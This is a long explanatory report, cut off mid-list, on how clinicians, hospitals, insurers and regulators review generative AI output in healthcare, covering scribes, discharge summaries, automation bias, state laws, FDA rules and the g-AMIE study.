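# Human review of generative AI in healthcare: who can reject an output and what records show it

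## How AI-generated content is reviewed in healthcare

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or audio from a prompt and source material. In healthcare it is mostly a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to the electronic health record where a hospital or practice keeps patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. An output is anything the model writes, such as a two-line message to a patient or a recommendation to refuse payment for an operation. In most uses so far, a person, called the reviewer, looks at the output before it takes effect.

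The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the clinician's role is changing "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Doctors and nurses who used to write notes and messages from scratch now accept, reject or revise what software has written. The agency acknowledges that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, and that they sometimes don't.

Most American doctors now use AI, but few health systems use generative AI throughout their organization. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72% of physicians reported at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade outlet, cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30%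 of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas and 2% had it across the whole enterprise.

### What the software produces

The best-known output is the clinical note from an ambient scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts the note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the usual sequence. The tool records the conversation with consent, a language model turns the recording into a formatted note, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, warns against reading the draft as a direct record of the visit, even though it can look like a transcript. A mistake can enter when sound becomes digital data, when the data become text, or when the text becomes a document. Some scribes also do more than draft notes. Epic, the largest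 US vendor of electronic health records, released one in February 2026 that queues up orders based on the conversation, so the reviewer may be approving a blood test as well as a note.

Use of AI scribes has grown fast. Microsoft, which sells one of the most widely used, counted 28 million patient encounters in the quarter to June 2026 in its *FY26 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference Call* (2026), and 30 million in the next quarter, up 70% from a year earlier, in its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Microsoft describes these encounters as "automated", but the scribe automates only the first draft of the note.

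*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University, 2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic's software had adopted an ambient AI scribe by June 2025. That count is probably generous, because it included hospitals whose parent health system had a scribe or was still installing one. Adoption was much lower in Britain. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to soon. In Spain, *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 million uses in one hospital network.

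A less common use of generative AI is drafting replies to patients. When a patient writes through an online portal, the software proposes an answer, and the clinician sends it, changes it or ignores it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 19% of physicians used such drafts, about double the 2024 share. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use, and the time savings were inconsistent. Many of those pilots used GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so the findings on quality may be out of date. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system whose staff have written over 55,000 patient messages with Epic's tool, still reports saving only nine seconds per comment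 on a test result.

Chart summaries and discharge summaries need different kinds of checking. A chart summary condenses a patient's record for a clinician about to see them. Epic reported in February 2026 that clinicians were using its version over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November figure, and by August it was live at more than 300 health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Clinicians generally read a chart summary without signing anything. A discharge summary, which somebody does sign, tells the next doctor what happened in hospital and what the patient should now take.

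*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, with clinicians scoring them blind. The AI's summaries were less complete than the physicians', more concise and about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted the AI's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. They rejected nine of the AI's summaries (3.1%) outright.

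Diagnostic and treatment suggestions are advice to the clinician rather than documents to send. In the American survey, 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, and 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, now the most common use. A summary of what guidelines recommend is hard to distinguish from a suggestion for the patient being treated.

Prescription renewals are repeat supplies of a drug that the patient already takes. Software can collect the request, check for warning signs such as an overdue blood test, and prepare the renewal for a signature or, in principle, issue it. Renewals are not among the seven leading uses in the American survey, but they matter here because the work is so repetitive that people keep asking whether each one needs a clinician.

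The last kind is material for coverage decisions, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care. Insurers call this process utilization review, or prior authorization when it happens before treatment. Clinics can use AI to fill in requests and draft appeals if the insurer says no, and insurers can use it to sort requests or recommend an answer. HIT Consultant cites a survey in which 37% of health systems used generative AI in billing and collections and 45% used some form of AI for denials. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* (2026) reports that staff at one medical group, Summit Health, accepted 92% of AI-written responses on medication requests without editing them.

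### One discharge summary, from draft to log

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure takes 40 mg a day of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys shed water. On her second day in hospital, the team doubles the dose to 80 mg because fluid has collected in her lungs. On the fifth day, blood tests show that her kidneys are strained, and the team returns the dose to 40 mg. She goes home on the seventh day, but the AI's draft discharge summary lists 80 mg daily. If her family doctor follows it, she could become dehydrated and need to go back to hospital.

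The software first gathers the week's notes, results and drug orders, and the model uses them to write a draft summary. Here the model has used the note from day two and missed the one from day five. A separate program could catch the error before any person sees it by comparing each dose in the draft with the current prescription and flagging the mismatch.

Next, the screen shows the draft beside its sources, often with a link from each statement to the passage behind it. In this case, the link is of limited help because clicking on "80 mg" opens a real doctor's note that contains that figure. Such links help reviewers catch facts that the model made up, but they do little to reveal outdated facts unless the reviewer notices the note's date and looks for a later one.

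The junior doctor discharging the patient then checks the draft. To catch the error, she has to compare the drug list with the discharge prescription or remember what happened on day five. Memory may be a weaker safeguard than it used to be. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall fewer details about their patients, because people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read (the "generation effect").

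After checking the draft, the reviewer accepts, edits or rejects it. Correcting a wrong dose from 80 to 40 stops the error as surely as rejecting the whole draft, so a low number of rejections doesn't show that reviewers are passive. How much physicians edit varies widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data for 960 scribe notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched, but one physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

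The stakes of the content also seem to matter. In *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system*, staff sent 90.4% of suggested appointment reminders unchanged but did not use 79.6% of suggested messages about abnormal readings. The suggestions in that study did not necessarily come from a language model. Reviewing an AI draft is also not reliably faster than writing from scratch. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial with simulated patients at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who started from AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner, but the margin of error included no time saved.

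After deciding whether to accept an output, the reviewer signs an attestation that they have checked it and take responsibility for it. When a senior doctor signs for an output that a junior doctor checked, the senior doctor may have checked it again or may only have added their name.

Once the summary is signed, the software releases it to the family doctor and the patient's portal. A pharmacist who sees 40 mg on the prescription and 80 mg in the summary may still catch the error and ring the ward, and so may the patient, who knows what dose she was taking last month. But the wrong dose is already in other people's files, and somebody has to correct every copy.

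Finally, the software keeps an audit log, a time-stamped record of who opened, changed, accepted or rejected what. The log does not help this patient, but it could help the hospital find others whose summaries list an outdated dose if it is detailed enough, which is a demanding condition.

### Four powers that people confuse

Hospitals and vendors often tell patients that a human can always overrule the AI. Overruling it could mean any of four actions, and different people have the power to take each one.

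Rejecting an output stops only that output from taking effect. The reviewer has this power, and in clinical work the reviewer is usually the clinician who signs. The junior doctor who rejects the furosemide summary protects her patient, but the same tool will write the next patient's summary in the same way.

Overriding a recommendation means deciding against it after receiving it. For example, a doctor overrides the software if it suggests 80 mg of a drug and she prescribes 40 mg. This doesn't stop the output, because she has already read it and it may stay on file with her decision, where a lawyer might later find it. In treatment, the clinician treating the patient has the power to override. In coverage review, that power belongs to whoever at the insurer may approve a request that the software would refuse. A doctor who disagrees with the insurer can appeal its decision but can't override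 it.

Suspending a tool means stopping its use throughout a clinic, hospital or health system. An individual doctor can usually leave a scribe switched off, but her colleagues can still use it. The organization's leadership normally holds the power to suspend a tool, through a committee or the department that runs the software, but exactly who can use that power is often unclear. ASTP (2025), the US federal office for health information technology, found that three-quarters of hospitals had several entities accountable for evaluating predictive AI, the older kind of software that scores a patient's risk. Sharing responsibility for evaluation doesn't establish who may suspend a tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of doctors wanted to be consulted about adopting tools, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for adoption.

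A manufacturer can voluntarily remove a product from the market for all customers, and a regulator can sometimes force it to. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in the UK, and the national medical device authorities in the EU. Their device powers apply only to software that the law treats as a medical device, which excludes many tools that draft notes and letters.

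Errors can repeat when the clinicians who reject outputs can't suspend the tool that produces them. A clinician who has seen the same dosing mistake three times can reject it each time. To protect another doctor's patient on another ward, she can only file a report, which the person able to suspend the tool may not read.

### Before release, after release, and what gets through

In the furosemide case, a person had to accept, edit or reject the summary before it reached anyone, which is review before release. In review after release, the output takes effect first, and people later check all outputs or a sample of them. Checking samples costs less and can expose a pattern that no single reviewer would notice, such as a tool regularly using old doses instead of new ones. However, some patients will have taken the wrong dose by the time anyone checks. Vendors are already reducing prior review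 of some administrative work. For example, Epic plans for its billing software to complete coding sessions and submit appeals on its own, within limits that each organization sets.

Reviewing AI output before release is safer in principle, but it provides no check if the reviewer clicks "accept" without reading. A more troubling problem is that reviewers who do read the output can still approve errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other information shows it is wrong. For example, a junior doctor might sign a draft that lists an incorrect dose of 80 mg, even with the correct prescription open in the next window. AHRQ notes that this tendency is worst under time pressure and heavy workload, which are the conditions that lead hospitals to buy these tools.

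AHRQ separates this from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system because it is usually right. A complacent reviewer stops looking for the error, while a biased one has the contrary evidence to hand and defers to the machine anyway. Experiments have measured how often reviewers miss errors, but the arithmetic that makes the answer important is short:

Released error rate = share of drafts that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

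Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them (5%) are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 of those (60%). The other 20 go out, so the released error rate is 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02, or 2%. This formula assumes that reviewers correctly fix every error they catch and add none of their own. It also gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a doubled dose, so anyone using it has to decide first which errors to count.

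Neither factor is easy to observe, and the figures that vendors and hospitals publish mostly don't measure them. Summit Health's staff accepted 92% of responses unedited, which could mean that the drafts were excellent or that staff had stopped reading them. Among the British general practitioners who used scribes, 32% said they met errors often or always, and 14% described errors with significant or critical implications, but doctors can only report the errors they noticed. To measure the share that they missed, somebody has to recheck released outputs against the recording or the medical record.

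The two factors are probably also related. If AHRQ is right that people grow less vigilant when a system rarely fails, then reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, and patients will not get the full benefit of a better model. The size of this effect has to be measured, and it matters to almost every proposal about who should do the reviewing.

There are six main views on who should be able to reject an output. One leaves the decision to the clinician who signs. Another, which applies only to insurance, would let only human reviewers deny coverage. A third would hold the manufacturer responsible for errors that reviewers cannot reasonably be expected to find, and a fourth would give control to the hospital, which can see a tool's record across all its patients. More recently, others have proposed automated checks on every output and human review of samples. The boldest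 proposal would let AI act without prior review in at least some tasks. Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers catch errors, whether they are free to reject an output they doubt, and whether records can prove that a review took place.

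## The case for leaving the decision to the clinician who signs

Letting the signing clinician decide would change current medical practice the least. A doctor who signs a discharge summary is responsible for it, whether she or a junior colleague wrote it. People who hold this view treat an AI draft as another text that a professional must check and then take responsibility for.

Part of the argument is that the clinician who signs is able to check the output against what happened to the patient. In the furosemide case, the discharging doctor could have remembered the change of dose, opened the prescription or asked the patient. Neither the software company nor a hospital committee could have done any of that before the summary went out. Anyone who proposes giving the power to reject to somebody else has to explain how that person would learn of the error in time.

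The rest of the case is about accountability. A clinician who signs carelessly can lose her license or face a malpractice suit, while a language model faces no comparable penalty. In the essay *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026), a physician, points out that software can't "hold a license, carry malpractice insurance, or testify in court". In California, only a licensed natural person may practice medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), so a doctor may use AI as a tool, but AI may not diagnose or treat a patient.

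### What medical boards expect of the doctor

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) gives the fullest statement of the doctor's duties in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). FSMB (2024) announced that delegates from the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards had adopted the guidance. FSMB can't discipline anyone, but these boards can. They regulate doctors and have no direct power over software, so it's unsurprising that their guidance makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm.

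FSMB expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care (the skill and care that a reasonably careful doctor would show), even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Doctors must also check that AI-written records are accurate. From 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common, 6% of state boards' disciplinary actions were for inadequate record-keeping. FSMB wants boards to apply more scrutiny as a tool's work comes closer to practicing medicine, so a diagnostic tool should get more scrutiny than scheduling software.

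State medical boards have started to write the clinician's responsibility into their policies. The New Mexico Medical Board (2025), for example, "will continue to hold licensees responsible for the care they provide", whether or not they use AI.

But FSMB asks more of a doctor who rejects the AI's advice than of one who accepts it. It expects a doctor who disagrees to write down why, and says the reason should generally be that following the advice would breach the standard of care. A doctor who agrees has to record how she used the output, but only has to be prepared to give her reasons. FSMB presumably wanted to stop doctors from dismissing good warnings, but the extra work gives reviewers an incentive to accept outputs when their job is to reject bad ones.

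Not everyone who holds this view puts the whole burden on the doctor. FSMB wants hospitals to give physicians performance reports on the tools they use. Pan, Liu and Liu go further in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* and would divide accountability by who controls what. Physicians would answer for the judgment in each case, their hospital for testing and monitoring the tool locally, and the developer for the model's design and known limitations. This version seems easier to defend, because a doctor can check a dose against a prescription but can't check how a company trained its model.

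### State laws that rely on a clinician's review

Several states have now built the clinician's review into law, and they attach quite different consequences to it.

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to put a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. They can omit the notice if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Legislators added that exemption by amendment in 2024, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed the notice requirement as existing law in August 2026.

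The exemption lets practices review a message instead of disclosing that AI drafted it. The statute sets no minimum for what counts as review, so a patient who receives a message without a notice can't tell whether her doctor wrote it or approved a draft after a two-second glance. The exemption also gives practices a reason to say that review took place, since most would presumably rather send a message that looks personal.

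Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, which include recommending treatment, to tell patients about it even if they review the output. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, also sets other conditions, including that the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. That wording, from the Texas Legislature's final text, is the same in the 2026 code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2026).

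An earlier version of the Texas bill required practitioners to check AI-created records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. FSMB had used almost the same words the year before. The legislature then replaced that phrase with the reference to the board's standards, so how careful a review has to be now depends on those standards. The duty is also a condition of using AI for diagnosis, so a doctor who uses an AI scribe only to draft notes may fall outside it, though she would still have the ordinary duty to keep accurate records.

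Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) puts the Texas penalties at $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, depending on intent. Repeat offenders can also lose their licenses, according to *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, a notice from TMLT, which insures Texas doctors.

Illinois is stricter, but only for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, aims to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Digital Health Insights reported that it bars AI from therapeutic decision-making but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not conduct therapy with a client, even if a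 therapist reads the transcript afterwards. Illinois legislators evidently thought that a professional's later check isn't enough for some work.

California's AB 1979 requires hospitals, clinics and practices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care, according to the summary that accompanies CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law also bars these providers from using AI to perform on its own any clinical function reserved by law for licensed people. It exempts messages and documents that involve no professional judgment, such as automatic reminders.

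In the spring version of the bill, no clinical decision could rest solely on the AI's output, and a professional had to exercise independent judgment when approving one. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, amendments over the summer dropped the first requirement and reduced the second to preserving the professional's ability to exercise that judgment. It seems a hospital could comply with the final law even if its doctors accepted every suggestion, provided they could have refused.

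There was a reasonable argument for softening the bill. The California Hospital Association objected that it would make hospitals legally responsible for something only the individual practitioner can do. A hospital can give a doctor time to review an output and a way to reject it, but it can't exercise her judgment for her. However, the same argument makes judgment very hard to regulate at all, because only the doctor can exercise it and only she knows whether she did.

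The Governor of California announced the new health laws in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". On the same day, Governor Newsom vetoed two bills that would have gone further. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad, partly because professionals would have had to approve routine screening results directly. The other bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians who override AI, which affects whether they are free to do so.

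### When the reviewer keeps software from being a medical device

Federal law also depends on the reviewer. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment would normally count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress exempted some of this software, called clinical decision support, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a product has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
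2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or published guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, so advice meant for patients doesn't count.
4. It lets that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer a range of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The fourth condition still applies, and the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what data they are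 based on. Software for urgent decisions has trouble qualifying because the clinician has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

Two programs built on the same language model could both recommend cutting a patient's furosemide from 80 mg to 40 mg. The one that also shows the kidney tests that prompted the advice and the relevant passage from a guideline may escape device regulation, while the one that shows only the new dose probably won't. Whether the doctor can check the advice is therefore part of the legal test for the product.

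However, the test covers what the developer intends and provides, not what doctors do. The first program could in principle remain exempt even if every doctor in the country accepted its advice without opening the guideline. The exemption is based on the assumption that doctors review the advice attentively, but the FDA doesn't have to check whether they do.

Language models make the fourth condition harder to apply. A model produces its answer through billions of calculations that no clinician can follow. It can write an explanation on request, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what led to the recommendation. Such a tool could qualify if "basis" means the evidence, since a doctor can check the kidney tests and the guideline and decide whether they support a lower dose. But if "basis" means the model's own reasoning, no current language model could qualify, and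 the FDA would have to treat every one that recommends treatment as a device.

FSMB takes something close to the first position for doctors. It would not ban "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to understand, because they may still help patients. The doctor doesn't have to explain each step but should offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and say why following it meets the standard of care. She can justify following the output by working through the case herself, but her interpretation of how a language model arrived at it will often be a guess.

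Checking the evidence is the more workable standard, but it takes time. A doctor who works out the right dose independently has done most of the work the software was supposed to save her. A reviewer can also examine every source on the screen and still miss an important one that the model left out, such as the day-five note in the furosemide case.

The condition doesn't apply to most scribes, because a tool that only writes up a visit doesn't recommend anything. A scribe that also suggests orders comes closer to being covered.

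### g-AMIE: a physician approves what the AI proposes

Google has built and tested g-AMIE, a system in which AI performs most of the tasks and a physician still makes the decision (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The name is short for "guardrailed AMIE", after an earlier Google system, AMIE, that held diagnostic conversations with patients. g-AMIE used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its design is probably more informative today than its scores.

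The AI, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text. It takes a history, asks questions to choose between possible diagnoses, and then reads back a summary for the patient to correct. It may not give individual medical advice, so it can't tell the patient what is wrong or what to do about it. A second AI agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

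After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews these later on a screen that Google designed with the help of ten doctors. The full transcript appears beside the note and the message, and the physician can edit everything except the transcript. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

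Vedadi and colleagues chose 60 medical conditions to test the system. A laboratory that runs simulated clinical exams turned the conditions into scenarios for trained actors. Each actor played the same patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had 20 clinicians each and had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and 19 independent physicians rated the results.

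| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favorable about overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

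The comparison favors the AI because the human clinicians had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular are used to telling patients what they think as they go along. An AI grader also scored the diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians and doesn't reproduce normal practice. Even so, g-AMIE seems to have done this particular job well. It made up or misremembered things no more often than the people did (12.5% of the time, against 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the physicians).

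The last row of the table matters most for the clinician-first view. The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The reviewers did consistently correct invented facts, and they sometimes added safety advice to the message. They may also have been editing for brevity or billing, which the raters didn't reward. But it's hard to read these numbers as strong evidence that an experienced physician's approval makes a good AI diagnosis better. The raters approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and their objections were mostly to the editing.

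Reviewing took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although that figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study. The AI's notes were much longer than the humans', and in interviews the reviewers said the work took considerable effort. They wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

That last complaint points to a weakness in the design. The best argument for leaving the decision to the signing clinician is that she knows the patient, but g-AMIE's reviewer has never met the patient and knows only what came out of the AI's interview. She has the license and the final say, but if the interview missed an important symptom, she can't find that out on her own unless she asks for a follow-up. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either human group, and no good clinician would ask about all of them. Still,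 the signs it missed were also absent from what the reviewer read.

### What a signature proves

People who hold this view have traditionally accepted a signature or an attestation as evidence of review. A signature or attestation costs almost nothing and names one person, and medical boards and courts already know how to handle it. It also gives the clinician a reason to read the document, because she knows her name will be on it.

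The objection is that a signature establishes who is responsible but is very little evidence that the signer paid attention. A doctor who spends four minutes comparing a discharge summary with the prescription leaves the same signature as one who clicks without scrolling. Castro, who wants a human to own every AI-written note, concedes that "clicking 'sign' is not the same as authorship." Most of the laws above have the same problem. A California practice that leaves the AI notice off a message implies that somebody read it, but the message can't show whether anybody did.

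Supporters reply that attestation should be improved. Castro would give no AI recommendation any authority until a human has explicitly attested to it, and would have hospitals keep audit trails that demonstrate "meaningful engagement". FSMB's demand for a rationale would also help, because it gives a board reasoning to assess rather than just a click. Pan and colleagues would design the attestation screen so that doctors have to write something specific to the patient instead of using stock phrases. They would require this only for high-risk decisions, such as chemotherapy doses, and ask for a brief check of low-risk work.

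Sorting by risk is sensible, because a doctor who had to justify every appointment reminder would soon paste in the same sentence each time. But Pan and colleagues put summaries of a patient's medication history in a low-risk group that they consider easy to verify, and the furosemide error was in that kind of summary. They rightly tell the clinician to look for outdated and missing information. That instruction would have worked only if the doctor had followed it, and a brief check leaves little evidence of whether the doctor did.

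A written reason is better evidence of careful review than a signature, because an inattentive doctor would struggle to write one that fits the case. But it is weaker evidence than it used to be, because software can now read the chart and write a plausible reason for the doctor.

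## The case for reserving coverage denials to human reviewers

Unlike most doctors who sign discharge summaries, the person who signs a coverage denial has almost never met the patient. That person also works for the company that would otherwise pay. Many American lawmakers have settled on a rule that lets software approve a coverage request but allows only a qualified person to deny one.

A hypothetical patient has back pain that runs down one leg. Her doctor asks the insurer to cover an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug near the spinal nerves. The insurer compares her records with written criteria, such as whether she has tried several weeks of physical therapy. If the records don't meet the criteria, the insurer can deny coverage on the ground that the injection isn't "medically necessary", meaning her condition doesn't justify it under the plan's rules.

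When software refuses the injection, it overrules a clinician who has examined the patient, whereas an approval follows that clinician's judgment. Unless a person checks the refusal, no clinician has supported the outcome. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, but a wrong refusal saves it money and leaves the patient in pain, so the insurer has little reason to look for wrong refusals.

The office of Senator Becker, who sponsored California's law on the subject, also published the argument that an algorithm doesn't have complete information about a patient's medical history. This is less persuasive, because the insurer's doctor works from the same file. A wrong denial leaves a patient who can't afford the operation unable to have it. Wrong approvals can hurt people too, since unnecessary surgery carries risks, but the patient and her doctor can still decide against an approved operation.

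### What insurers want from automation

Insurers' first argument is speed. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that in 2025 insurers took a median of about a day to answer an ordinary prior authorization request, when federal rules allowed about two weeks. KFF attributes some of this speed to technology.

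The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, makes the argument about cost. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work in prior authorization. It also reports that prior authorization helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient services from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

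The third argument is that a fixed rule gives the same result every time, while two nurses may read the same criteria differently. This argument supports older software better than language models, which can answer the same question differently on a second try.

Most of this supports automating approvals, which a rule reserving only denials to human reviewers already allows. Insurers have largely accepted human review of denials. In June 2025 a group of them pledged to give more approvals in real time by 2027, and said that medical professionals would continue to review requests refused for clinical reasons. How much those professionals must do in a review is still disputed.

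### Who may deny, and on what information

The best-known rule is California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Insurers had denied about a quarter of health insurance claims in the state the year before, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care isn't necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient and can't rely solely on group data.

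Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, read the law as barring AI from making any medical-necessity determinations. The wording partly supports this reading, because the sentence that reserves these determinations to licensed people doesn't mention denials. An insurer whose software approves requests has to rely on the law's preceding sentence, which forbids only denying, delaying and modifying.

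SB 1120 lets state regulators inspect the software for audits and compliance reviews. Insurers must describe its use and oversight in their written policies and periodically review its performance. California law also requires a denial sent to a doctor to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). But the law does not set a minimum review time or require a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

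Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, follows federal rules instead. Since January 2024, plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. CMS explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but not one that relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's circumstances. For example, a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending nursing-home care. A physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a denial before the plan issues it. The plan must give specific reasons in writing and keep its records for ten years. A committee led by the plan's medical director must also review its coverage policies every year.

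Other states passed laws in 2025, some of which took effect only in 2026, and small differences in wording matter a great deal:

- **Texas** (SB 815) bars software from making a denial "wholly or partly". Older Texas law already sends proposed denials to a physician or other appropriate clinician. The insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's use of the software at any time.
- **Nebraska** (LB 77) only stops AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial, and requires insurers to disclose that they use it.
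- **Maryland** (HB 820) has rules close to California's. A physician, or a panel that includes one, makes the denial, and insurers report to the state each quarter on whether they used AI in denials.
- **Arizona** (HB 2175) requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

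If a doctor in Nebraska glances at the software's recommendation and clicks "deny", the insurer can argue that AI wasn't the sole basis for the denial. In Texas, the same click looks like a violation because the software at least partly made the decision. Arizona's law requires the most from the reviewer. Its duty is close to one California removed from its hospital bill in 2026, and it will be hard to enforce because the medical director is the main witness to whether she exercised any judgment.

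State insurance laws don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with job-based coverage. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not when the plan first denies the claim.

### WISeR: a paid vendor and a required clinician

Traditional Medicare rarely asked for prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including epidural steroid injections. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

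1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the vendor, directly or through Medicare's regional claims contractor. A doctor who skips this step can treat the patient, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.
2. The vendor checks details such as the patient's Medicare number. It can dismiss an invalid request without considering medical necessity.
3. The vendor's software and staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. An approval needs no clinician.
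4. If the request appears to fail, a clinician working for the vendor must conduct a medical review and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria.
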